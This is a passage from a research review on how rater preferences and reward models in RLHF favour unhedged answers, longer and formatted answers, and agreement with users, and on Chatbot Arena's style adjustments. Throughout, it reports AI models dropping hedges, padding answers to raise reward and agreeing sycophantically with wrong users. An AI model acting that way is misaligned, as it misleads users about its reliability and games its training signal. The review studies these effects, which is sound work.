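The votes don't prove that, though, because nobody varied the citations experimentally. Longer answers have room for more citations of every kind, and voters favoured longer answers. Some pages that the language model called irrelevant were on a related subject, and a voter might have found them useful. Contradicting citations had no significant effect, perhaps because voters missed them or because 800 conversations were too few to detect one.

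Professionals with good reason to check also miss errors. In May 2026, Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* reported that the New York Times had found several invented or misattributed quotations in *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI reshapes reality.

### Do raters like confidence or dislike doubt?

Hosking's assertive answers expressed both more confidence and less doubt than the hesitant ones. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) separated these two differences by sorting text into three kinds: statements with a marker of certainty ("I'm 100% certain it's Nouakchott"), statements with a hedge ("I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott"), and plain statements ("It's Nouakchott").

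Zhou and colleagues searched four public preference datasets for hedges and markers of certainty. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Markers of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. In direct comparisons, raters chose plain text 9% more often than text with a marker of certainty, and hedged text 9% less often than plain text. Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters are biased against doubt but not in favour of certainty.

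The bias is small. Plain text beat hedged text in about 52% of comparisons if "9% less often" refers to a ratio, or about 55% if it refers to percentage points. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, these rates correspond to reward differences of 0.09 and 0.18. One of the four datasets has a name that describes it as synthetic, so its labels may not reflect human choices.

Hosking's scores suggest that raters penalize hesitation more than they reward assertiveness. Raters scored the hesitant answers lowest of any version, while asking the model to be assertive raised scores only slightly. Kabir's word counts are consistent with this, since ChatGPT's convincing answers had fewer tentative words but no more words expressing certainty.

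Readers take plain statements as confident, so these can mislead even without a phrase like "I'm certain". Zhou and colleagues showed this with a game in which 25 people saw questions about the capitals of little-known countries and the opening words of a chatbot's reply. Players decided whether to rely on the reply or look the answer up. They relied on it nearly 90% of the time, whether it began with a marker of certainty or was plain. When it began with a hedge, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time.

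Raters who can't tell which of two answers is correct often have good reason to pick the one without a hedge. When Zhou and colleagues put multiple-choice questions to nine models from 2023, 53% of answers with a marker of certainty were right, compared with 32% of those with a hedge. Zhou and colleagues also didn't control for correctness in the preference datasets, so raters there may have rejected some hedged texts because the texts were wrong.

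When a developer trains on that choice, a model can earn the higher reward by learning to answer correctly or by dropping "I'm not sure, but" from the same wrong answer. Dropping the words is much easier. Once the model does this, people can no longer use hedges to spot likely errors, so the raters' rule of thumb stops working.

### What reward models do with a hedge

Reward models penalize hedges far more than the raters in Zhou's datasets did. Zhou and colleagues tested a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source project, that was trained on those datasets. They gave it a question asking for a country's capital, followed by only the opening words of a reply. On average, plain openings scored 4.03, openings that expressed certainty scored 0.82, and hedged openings scored −1.86.

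The 5.89 difference in score between plain and hedged openings would mean that raters choose the plain one 99.7% of the time, but in the preference data they chose it little more than half the time. Some of this gap may come from the test itself, since the reward model's training data didn't include replies that stop before the answer. But the scores follow the same order as the raters' preferences, with plain text first and hedges last.

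Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, isolated the effect of stated confidence by adding a line to complete answers that gave a confidence level from 0 to 10. When two copies of the same answer differed only in this level, reward models consistently scored the copy with 7 to 10 higher than the copy with 0 to 3, whether raters had originally chosen or rejected the answer. The reward models also picked the worse of two different answers much more often when it had a high confidence level and the better answer had a low one.

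This preference is hard to trace to raters. Leng and colleagues point out that preference datasets rarely contain stated confidence scores, so raters had few chances to reward them. The reward models must have generalized from something else, such as a dislike of hedges or an association in ordinary text between high numbers and good things.

Newer reward models still have the problem. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five, including the one that led a standard leaderboard at the time. By their standard, a reward model should score a correct answer stated directly highest, followed by a correct answer with a hedge, a wrong answer with a hedge, and a wrong answer stated directly. A model may therefore give a correct answer a lower score for hedging, as long as it still scores that answer above a wrong one.

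Reward models often scored a correct answer below a wrong one when the correct answer was hedged. Fein and colleagues measured how often each of five reward models scored a correct answer above a wrong one, then added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to the start of only the correct answer and measured again. Accuracy fell by 22.6 percentage points on average. The smallest drop was 9.4 points, for the OpenAssistant model that Zhou and colleagues had tested, and the largest was 30.6. On school mathematics questions, the leaderboard's top model scored the hedged correct answer above the unhedged wrong one only 26.5% of the time, well below the 50% expected by chance.

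In the pasta example, this means that Answer B could lose to Answer A merely because it began by admitting some doubt.

Wrong answers scored higher without a hedge. When both versions of an answer were wrong, the leaderboard's top model scored the hedged version higher in at most 10% of cases, depending on the set of questions. A language model trained on such rewards would earn the highest scores by stating everything flatly, whether or not it was likely to be right.

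The results are better for explicit confidence ratings. Fein and colleagues also labeled answers "low", "medium" or "high" confidence, and checked whether reward models gave their highest score to a confident label more often on questions they could answer correctly. On a scale from 0 (no relationship) to 1, the correlation was 0.35 for the best model and practically zero for the OpenAssistant model. Some newer reward models therefore weakly account for whether the confidence is justified.

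This evidence is about reward models, not directly about raters. Fein and colleagues did not ask any raters, who might forgive a hedge on an answer they know to be right.

### Overconfidence in trained models

Zhou and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-3: the original, one that OpenAI had fine-tuned on example answers, and one that had also gone through RLHF. The first two used more hedges than markers of certainty, while the RLHF version used more markers of certainty. The same reversal appeared in Meta's Llama 2 models, but the researchers could compare only the original with the finished chat model, so they could not tell which stage of training caused it.

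The prompts help explain why this happened even though the raters had shown no preference for markers of certainty. Most prompts told the model to express its level of confidence, which ruled out a plain statement. The model had to express either certainty or doubt, and the OpenAssistant reward model scored certainty much higher. When a prompt just asked the question, only about 5% of answers contained either kind of marker, so in ordinary use these models mostly gave plain statements, which readers take as confident.

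Leng and colleagues found a similar shift in stated confidence. Before preference training, their models gave a wide range of confidence scores on a test of common-sense questions. Afterwards, the scores clustered near the top. The researchers say this training worsened calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. When a well-calibrated model states 70% confidence, it is right about 70% of the time.

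Their own results are more mixed. After preference training, Llama3-8B's calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) fell in 9 of 12 comparisons. For Mistral-7B answering directly, it rose on 5 of 6 tests, but by less than 0.02 each time. The gap can shrink because a model becomes more accurate while staying just as confident. On school mathematics with step-by-step reasoning, Llama3-8B's accuracy rose from 55% to 74%, and its calibration error fell by nearly the same amount, from 0.44 to 0.26. Its stated confidence remained almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, scoring 0.52 on a measure where 0.5 is chance.

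Hosking and colleagues found similar, tentative evidence. Llama 2 13B, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same level of rated quality. They call this preliminary because the two models differ in many ways besides their training on human feedback.

All of these models are now several generations old, but more recent measurements show that most wrong answers still come without a warning. *Wrong with Confidence* (November 2026) counted how often models hedged without being asked to. It found no hedge in 75.3% of wrong answers, though only 2.1% were outright assertive. Models hedged more often when they were wrong (24.7%) than when they were right (11.1%). Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40%, so a hedge is some sign of an error, but the lack of one is little reassurance.

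Vague questions made this worse. When a question didn't specify what it referred to, models usually guessed and answered as if nothing were missing. Only 27 of 471 such answers mentioned the missing information or stated what the model had assumed.

Models do better when asked to give their confidence as a number. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a small private set of multiple-choice questions, two models gave better-calibrated confidence scores than the human tester. Newer models were not always better than older ones, and Claude Opus 4.6 was consistently underconfident, the opposite of what the work on reward models would predict. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested models as judges of whether a text was faithful to its source. Newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave verdicts that matched their stated confidence better than those of models from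 before 2025. This is an improvement in consistency, which doesn't show that the verdicts were correct.

Models may also have better information about their own accuracy than they express. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a well-calibrated signal of whether an answer was likely to be right in the internal activity of several models. The pattern of activity behind their stated confidence was almost unrelated to that signal. Giving such a model better information about its accuracy would not by itself fix how confident it sounds, because its wording doesn't use the information it already has.

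It is unclear how much of today's overconfidence comes from raters. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) summarises earlier research in which models are fairly well calibrated after learning to predict text and become less so in later training. It cites reward models' tendency to score confident answers higher as one cause. But much of that later training now uses answers that a program can check. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that this kind of reward depends only on whether the answer is correct, not on the model's stated confidence. A wrong answer gets the same reward whether or not the model expresses doubt, so a model can become overconfident in this training without a rater ever seeing its answers.

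## Do raters let padding and decorative formatting pass?

Raters pick the longer of two answers somewhat more often than the shorter one. They may be letting padding pass, or longer answers may tend to contain more of what people want, and the main studies can't fully separate these explanations. The studies show more clearly that a slight preference for length in the ratings can lead a model trained on them to write answers twice as long. On a public voting site, headings, lists and bold text affected votes much less than length did.

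### Useful length and padding

Padding is text that a reader could skip without missing anything useful. Answer B in the pasta example is two sentences long. A writer could triple its length by adding advice to taste the pasta as it cooks, or to use a pressure cooker, which makes water boil at a higher temperature. Restating the question, putting the main point in bold under a heading, and offering further help at the end could add just as many words, but the restated question and the offer of help would give the cook nothing to use.

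OpenAI told the raters evaluating InstructGPT to mark down rambling answers, so a rater who let padding pass missed a fault. But a correlation between length and preference can't show that raters make this mistake. Suppose that half the longer answers in a dataset contain useful detail and win 72% of their comparisons, while the other half are padded and win 40%. Longer answers then win 56% overall, even though raters are penalizing padding. They would also win 56% if raters couldn't tell padding from detail and mildly liked both.

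In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) treat length as a confounder because it can affect the reward directly and also tends to accompany content that people value. They found that a reward model trained on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data gave longer answers higher rewards. They argue that this contradicts what people want, because length alone shouldn't decide how helpful an answer is. But the same pattern would appear if raters wanted detail and the longer answers had more of it.

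A cleaner test would show raters the same content at two lengths. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* trains a reward model on such pairs, along with pairs of similar length but different content. Both kinds of pairs would also work for testing raters.

### How much of the reward comes from length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of a model's improvement in training came from writing longer answers. They trained a reward model on each of three datasets, then trained a 7-billion-parameter language model against each reward model. Only one dataset, WebGPT, records the choices of human raters, who compared long answers to general questions. In Stack, a set of technical questions from Stack Exchange websites, the preferred answer is the one with more upvotes. RLCD has no human choices. A language model wrote both answers, and the dataset's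 creators used prompts such as "generate unhelpful outputs" to make one worse.

Training made the answers longer on all three. The average rose from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words) on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. The average reward rose too. To find out how much of that gain came from length, Singhal and colleagues

- sorted the answers from before and after training into buckets 20 tokens wide,
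- measured how much the average reward rose within each bucket,
- averaged these gains, giving more weight to buckets with more answers, and
- divided the result by the total gain in reward.

Here is an invented example with two buckets, in which a model writes 100 answers before training and 100 after.

| Length | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 81–100 tokens | 80 answers, average reward 1.0 | 20 answers, average reward 1.1 |
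| 101–120 tokens | 20 answers, average reward 2.0 | 80 answers, average reward 2.2 |
| All answers | average reward 1.20 | average reward 1.98 |

The total gain is 0.78. The gains within the two buckets are 0.1 and 0.2, which average 0.15 because each bucket holds 100 of the 200 answers. That average is 19% of the total gain. The other 81% comes from writing fewer short answers and more long ones.

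In the real experiment, gains within length buckets made up 2% of the total on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The 2% is unreliable because few WebGPT answers from before and after training were similar in length. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the training with a stronger penalty for moving away from the base policy, which held the WebGPT answers to about 120 tokens. The shares were then 15% on WebGPT, 19% on RLCD and 57% on Stack. They conclude that shifts in length explain 70% to 90% of the improvement on WebGPT and RLCD, although the first WebGPT figure implies 98%.

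Stack probably differs because its answers were already close to the experiment's length limit before training, so the model had little to gain by writing more. Singhal and colleagues add that technical questions may depend more on qualities other than length.

The bucket method does not separate the effect of length from the effect of what the added text contains. If the model learned to add a useful example to each answer, its answers would move to a longer bucket, and the calculation would count most of the resulting gain as a length effect. The results show that the model earned its reward by writing more, but not that the extra text was padding.

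Another of their experiments suggests that some of it wasn't. They replaced the reward model with a formula that rewards an answer only for being close to a target length, and set the target above the base policy's average. AI judges built to imitate human raters preferred the resulting model's answers to the base policy's 56% of the time on WebGPT and 64% on RLCD. Models trained with the real reward models did about the same, at 58% and 63%.

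The AI judges may favour length, but they didn't always prefer longer answers. When Singhal and colleagues drew eight answers from the base policy and kept the longest, it won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, though these answers were longer on average than those of the model trained for length. Removing the penalty for moving away from the base policy during length training also made answers longer and lowered win rates. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty discourages repetitive filler, which the base policy would rarely write, so the model has to reach the target length by being more descriptive.

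### How a slight preference for length grows

The WebGPT raters chose the longer answer 55.7% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of only 0.23 under the Bradley–Terry formula. But when the reward model trained on their choices scored eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between reward and length averaged 0.72.

Singhal and colleagues traced this to how the reward model learned. On most pairs it barely preferred either answer, and it predicted the raters' choices correctly only 61.5% of the time. When it was confident, it usually favoured the longer answer, and most of its confident mistakes were on pairs where raters had chosen the shorter one. Length is much easier for a reward model to learn to detect than a good explanation. Wu's experiment with swapped labels showed that random errors in the labels make this worse.

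Training then amplifies this preference. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using a dataset in which the preferred summaries were slightly longer than the rejected ones. During training, the summaries roughly doubled in length, becoming far longer than the ones raters had preferred. The length of the text they shared with the original post also doubled, though raters had only slightly preferred copying.

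Lists became more common with training even when the data showed no visible preference for them. In the conversations Eisenstein and colleagues used to train a helpful assistant, about 8% of preferred answers and about 8% of rejected ones were in list form. After training, the share was roughly 50% for three of the five reward models, and for the average of all five. Raters may have been indifferent to lists, or they may have liked them but marked those answers down for some other weakness. Either way, an assistant that constantly writes lists is not good evidence that raters kept choosing them.

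Training can lengthen or shorten answers, depending on what the reward model has learned to score highly. When Eisenstein and colleagues rewarded summaries for being consistent with the source article, the summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, since a vague summary contains less that could be wrong. That reward came from labels about whether one text supports another, not from preferences.

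### When people want the longer answer

A developer could respond by removing the influence of length from the reward model. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* that this goes too far, because the right length depends on the question. In their view, people who ask for an explanation "like I'm five" usually want a fuller answer, while someone who asks what makes garlic spicy wants a direct one.

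A standard reward model trained on the WebGPT choices predicted the raters' choices 62.2% of the time. Accuracy fell to 59.1% when the training data was balanced so that the preferred answer was longer as often as it was shorter by the same amount. It fell to 57.9% with a method that splits the reward into a quality part and a length part and discards the length part. The paper's own method, which keeps both parts and learns from the prompt how much length should count, reached 63.2%.

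The drop in accuracy shows that raters' choices partly follow length, but not that those choices were right. If raters had rewarded padding by mistake, a reward model that ignored padding would also have become worse at predicting their choices.

Bu and colleagues also report results for queries they label length-sensitive or length-neutral. According to their appendix, a pair counted as length-neutral if the rater had chosen the shorter answer and as length-sensitive otherwise, so the labels reflect the rater's choice rather than what the question needed. On the length-sensitive queries, the standard reward model picked the wrong answer 19% of the time, and the reward models with length removed did so about 45% of the time. This gap is not strong evidence that some questions call for longer answers, because a reward model that favors longer answers will almost automatically do well on pairs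 where the longer answer won.

Their analysis of questions about academia, cooking, baking and law is better evidence because it groups questions by topic. The correlation between length and human ratings varied by topic, and the adaptive reward model followed this variation more closely than the standard one did.

They also trained language models with each reward model and had GPT-4o compare the answers.

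| Reward model | Average answer length in tokens | Wins against the standard version | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 261 | – | – |
| Balanced data | 125 | 25% | 45% |
| Length part discarded | 206 | 28% | 31% |
| Length adapted to the prompt | 228 | 37% | 28% |

If GPT-4o favours long answers, that could explain why the 125-token answers did so badly, but not why the 228-token answers beat the standard version's 261-token ones. Some of the standard version's extra length was apparently unnecessary. But adapting length to the prompt was not consistently better. With two other base models, the standard reward model predicted raters' choices slightly better than the adaptive one.

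Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Bias Substitution* that a length penalty had the side effect of making a model overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions.

### Length and formatting on Chatbot Arena

The largest body of evidence on formatting comes from Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena, now Arena), a public website where visitors ask a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the answer they prefer. The site ranks models by fitting a Bradley–Terry formula to the votes. Voters get no instructions about padding, so a vote for a padded answer doesn't break any rule they were given.

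In *Does style matter?* (2024), LMSYS, the research group then running the site, added four features to the formula: the answer's length and its numbers of headings, lists and bold passages.

P(A beats B) = σ(s(A) − s(B) + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + w₃z₃ + w₄z₄)

Here s is each model's strength, and z and w are differences and weights like those in the earlier regression on traits. Because each model has its own strength, the weight for length reflects whether models do better than usual when their answer is longer than their opponent's.

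LMSYS divided each difference by the sum of the two values, then normalized the result. Twenty extra tokens therefore count much more when the answers have 20 and 40 tokens (20/60, or 0.33) than when they have 500 and 520 (20/1,020, or 0.02).

| Features in the formula | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |

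An answer one normalized unit longer than an otherwise equal answer would win about 56% of votes. If it were one unit ahead on lists instead, it would win about 51%. The weight for lists is more than three times as large when the formula leaves out length, so much of the apparent preference for lists is a preference for the longer answers that contain them.

These weights are small, but models differ in style so consistently that including them changed the ranking. With all four features included, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. The top model stayed first. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to a tie for first.

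The adjusted ranking is an imperfect measure of substance. LMSYS points out that working through a reasoning problem step by step can make an answer both longer and better. The formula may attribute part of that benefit to length, and a model that explains its reasoning would then lose some credit it had earned. LMSYS said it hoped to run randomized trials, which would better separate style from content.

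In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emoji and tone to the formula. A language model classified the tone of each reply. Emoji had a weight of almost zero (−0.004), compared with 0.238 for length. Positive tones had small positive weights, while neutral and negative tones had small negative ones. Before any adjustment for length or other factors, very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Voters may have liked the friendliness, or very positive replies may have been better in other ways.

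Users may also have asked for a particular tone. Very negative replies beat neutral ones 54% of the time, and Arena's *Sentiment Control*, a later version of the article, suggests this is because some people ask a chatbot to insult them for fun.

### The Llama 4 dispute

The tone study appeared in the same month as a dispute over a model that seemed designed to win votes. Tech Edition (2025) reported that a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick had reached second place on the site. Meta had disclosed that this version was experimental and "optimised for conversationality", but developers could only download a different version.

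LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the comparisons. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the experimental version consistently wrote longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons. LMArena then tested the public version, and AI News reported that it ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

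LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the model to appeal to voters (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Meta replied that it experiments with many versions of its models. LMArena's rules had not specifically forbidden customized entries, and heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name.

The two versions are closely related, so the gap between them suggests that a developer can raise a model many places in the ranking by tuning its style. The experimental version also fell when LMArena adjusted for style and tone, which supports this. But Meta may have changed more than the style, and the published comparisons don't isolate which changes won votes. Commentators often mentioned the emoji, though the near-zero weight in LMArena's regression makes the longer answers a more likely cause.

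### How the site handles style in 2026

LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, an outside tracker, lists the style-controlled ranking as Arena's default view for text in late October 2026. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 Arena removed style control from its ranking of search models, because style affected votes differently there and it wanted to study how.

Arena has since used the same approach for biases unrelated to how an answer is written. In May 2026, it began counting votes from comparisons made partway through a chat. In these, voters favoured the answer on the left, and models from the same company as the earlier replies had an advantage. Arena added a term to the formula for each bias.

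Arena also tightened the rules at issue in the Llama 4 dispute. Under the April 2026 policy in its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a developer who wants an early listing must confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the model if the two differ. Developers may still test several unreleased variants anonymously and see the results. A company could therefore try different styles and release the most popular one without breaking this rule, and the ranking would correct only for the features in its formula.

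Arena launched a ranking in June 2026 for AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of just answering questions. Besides votes, the ranking uses signs of whether the work was useful, such as whether people downloaded the files an agent made or had to ask it to try again.

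## Do raters reward answers that agree with the user?

Unlike padding, agreement is a fault only when the user is wrong. Sycophancy means agreeing with or praising a user who needs a correction or a more qualified answer. A rater who picks the more agreeable of two answers may be rewarding sycophancy, but if the user was right, the rater may just be picking the correct answer.

Raters are somewhat more likely to pick the answer that agrees more with the user, and much of this preference seems to come from cases where the user was right. But in two of three large datasets, raters also slightly favoured answers that agreed when they shouldn't have.

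### Sycophancy in AI assistants

The best-known evidence against raters comes from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They began with five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and tested them in four ways:

- They asked for feedback on a poem, an argument or a maths solution, and said that they liked it, disliked it or had written it. The assistants' comments became warmer or harsher to match.
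- They challenged answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions and GPT-4 on 42%, often when the first answer had been right.
- They hinted at a wrong answer to a factual question. This lowered accuracy by up to 27%, with Llama 2 the worst affected.
- They asked for an analysis of a famous poem but named the wrong poet. The assistants frequently went along with this, though they could name the right poet when asked.

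These assistants are now old, and later ones vary widely. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026), a study from Meta, tested 14 newer models on messages written to invite sycophancy. The rate of sycophancy ranged from 0.2% for Claude 4.6 Opus to 48% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic still collects human preferences, so training on them evidently doesn't have to produce a sycophantic model.

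### Which traits predict raters' choices

All five of the older assistants had learned partly from human feedback, so Sharma and colleagues looked for the cause in raters' choices. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. They had GPT-4 judge each pair on 23 traits, such as truthfulness, politeness and agreement with the user, recording for each trait whether one answer had more of it or the two were about equal. They then fitted a regression of the kind described earlier, starting from the assumption that every weight was close to zero.

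The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices in pairs it had not seen. A 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data predicted about 72%, so the list of traits captures nearly everything that model had learned to use.

Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was one of the traits that best predicted which answer won. It stayed near the top when the researchers left out part of the data or removed other traits, though an authoritative tone sometimes predicted wins better. Truthfulness also helped an answer win. No single trait changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. A 6-point advantage means winning 56% of comparisons, or a reward difference of 0.24 under the Bradley–Terry formula. That advantage is almost the same size as the WebGPT raters' preference for longer answers, which went along with a doubling of answer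 length in training.

This trait may not measure sycophancy, however. GPT-4 judged which answer agreed better with the user's "preferences, biases, and beliefs", whether or not the beliefs were true. If someone who doesn't eat meat asks for dinner ideas, a vegetarian recipe matches their preferences better than a steak does, and raters should choose it.

Including truthfulness in the regression should help, because it then compares equally truthful answers. But GPT-4 also judged the truthfulness, and it will have missed some errors. Users are often right, so answers that agree with them tend to be true. When GPT-4 misses a difference in truthfulness between two answers, the regression can attribute the raters' choice to agreement when they made it for accuracy.

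The ranking of traits also slightly favors agreement, because it compares the combined effect of two kinds of agreement with the effects of single traits. GPT-4 judged separately whether an answer agreed with what the user had stated and with what the user had implied, but Sharma and colleagues could not reliably separate the two effects, so they reported them together.

### Choosing between a correction and a convincing falsehood

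To study cases where the user was definitely wrong, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions. About half came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly, and from a podcast that debunks health fads. GPT-4 suggested the rest, and one of the researchers checked them. The easiest included the claim that climate change is a hoax, and the hardest included the claim that Georgia grows more peaches than any other US state (California does).

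In each prompt, a user stated a misconception and asked for a comment. The researchers prepared three kinds of answer:

- a bare correction, such as "I don't think that's right",
- a paragraph that explained why the user was wrong, and
- a paragraph that agreed with the user and argued for the false belief.

The Claude 2 reward model, which Anthropic trained partly on human choices, scored the sycophantic paragraph above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the sycophantic paragraph, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic one higher 45% of the time.

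The 95% figure is weak evidence of a preference for agreement, because a bare correction only contradicts the user, and a reward model that favors detailed answers would reject it for its lack of detail alone. The 45% figure comes from a fairer comparison, against corrections with explanations, but the sycophantic answers still had an advantage. Sharma and colleagues told a model to write deceptive paragraphs, then used a reward model to pick the best of 4,096 attempts for each misconception. They describe no such selection for the explained corrections. This advantage makes sense for testing how raters would cope with a highly capable sycophant, which was their aim, but it makes the result a poor guide to ordinary answers.

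Some of the hardest "misconceptions" may not be false. The researchers counted a claim as harder if Claude 2 rated it more likely to be true, so any true claims in the collection would tend to end up in the hardest group. That group includes debatable claims, such as that learning foreign languages improves critical thinking.

The researchers then showed the sycophantic paragraph and the explained correction to human raters, five for each misconception, and collected 1,330 judgments. The raters tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions.

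These raters were reading replies to a stranger's misconception, so the sycophantic paragraph did not flatter them, though some may have shared the belief. They were also told not to look anything up. A rater who chose the false paragraph had probably found its argument convincing or already believed the claim. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people miss well-argued errors than that they enjoy agreement. Even "miss" is slightly strong, because the raters were asked only to judge which answer was better.

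In this design, the answer that agrees with the user is always the false one, so we can't separate the effect of agreement from the effect of falsehood. A cleaner test would show raters the same pair of answers after two prompts. In the pasta example, the user could claim in one prompt that water boils hotter at 2,500 metres and mention only the altitude in the other. If raters chose Answer A more often after the first prompt, they would be rewarding the agreement itself.

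### What optimization did to sycophancy

If raters' choices teach a reward model to score sycophantic answers higher, optimizing against that reward model should make a language model more sycophantic. Sharma and colleagues found that it sometimes did. They used the Claude 2 reward model to pick the best of N answers from an earlier Anthropic model, with N up to 32. As N grew, however, the selected answers became less likely to accept a user's wrong suggestion or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem.

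Reinforcement learning produced different results. As Claude 2 was trained, it gave more biased feedback and repeated the wrong poet's name more often. A different model, trained with another reward model, gave more biased feedback and accepted more wrong suggestions, but showed no clear trend on the poetry test. Sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training had contributed to it.

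The researchers also got best-of-N sampling with the Claude 2 reward model to consistently select less sycophantic answers, without retraining the reward model. Before each conversation, they inserted an exchange in which the user asks for honest answers and the assistant agrees to give them. The reward model could apparently distinguish sycophantic answers from honest ones to some extent, but its scores gave the difference too little weight when the user hadn't asked for honesty.

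On the hardest misconceptions, the unmodified reward model picked a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time when choosing among 4,096 answers from a model told to deceive. A judge that always picked a truthful answer when there was one would have chosen a sycophantic answer about 25% of the time. So for about half of these misconceptions, the reward model preferred a sycophantic answer even though a truthful one was available.

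### When the user is right

Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured whether the user deserved agreement, which the regression on HH-RLHF had left out. They sampled up to 50,000 examples each from HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, a dataset in which raters in five countries chose among four answers. They kept the 41,783 examples in which the user made a claim.

An AI grader, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, gave each claim a label such as valid, invalid, contested, unsupported or impossible to verify. It then rated each answer on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit agreement. The table compares the answer raters chose with one they rejected. The gap is the share of comparisons in which the chosen answer was more agreeable minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

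| Dataset | Chosen answer more agreeable | Equal | Chosen answer less agreeable | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call this preference weak. The gaps are small partly because the two answers in many pairs were equally agreeable. When they differed, the more agreeable answer won 59% of the time in HH-RLHF (35.5 out of 60.4) and in Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment.

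What the preference means depends on the user's claim. These are the gaps for some of the groups that the paper reports:

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

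In HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, raters favoured agreement much more clearly when the user made a valid factual claim than when the user made an invalid moral claim, which is roughly what a developer would want. In Chatbot Arena, raters favoured agreement most when the user made an invalid moral claim, where an answer should usually disagree.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues say only that each group had more than 100 comparisons. If the group behind the +23.4 had barely more than that, chance alone could shift the figure by about 13 points in either direction. The two answers in Chatbot Arena also usually come from different models, so voters may have preferred the more agreeable model for its other qualities.

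The user's attitude mattered too. The gap was +21.8 when Chatbot Arena users made a valid claim and seemed closed to criticism, but −3.5 when they made an invalid claim and seemed open to criticism. These users cast the votes themselves, so some people who invite correction apparently reward it.

### What the Meta study leaves standing

These results weaken the idea that raters simply like flattery, but they don't show that raters penalize it. The grader also flagged answers that agreed with the user when they should have challenged them, and answers that strongly challenged a valid claim. The most informative comparisons are those where only one of the two answers had a given fault.

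| Dataset | Wrongly agreed: only the chosen answer | Wrongly agreed: only the rejected answer | Wrongly challenged: only the chosen answer | Wrongly challenged: only the rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 8.8% | 6.4% | 5.9% | 8.5% |
| Chatbot Arena | 10.9% | 8.8% | 2.2% | 6.3% |
| Community Alignment | 6.6% | 6.5% | 1.1% | 1.7% |

Raters did not penalize answers for wrongly agreeing with the user. When only one of two answers did so, raters chose it 58% of the time in HH-RLHF and 55% in Chatbot Arena, and they were evenly split in Community Alignment. They did penalize answers for wrongly challenging the user, rejecting them 74% of the time in Chatbot Arena when the other answer lacked this fault.

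Training on these choices would penalize a model for contradicting a user who is right but not for agreeing with one who is wrong. But the comparisons don't control for length, detail or anything else that raters might have liked about the sycophantic answers.

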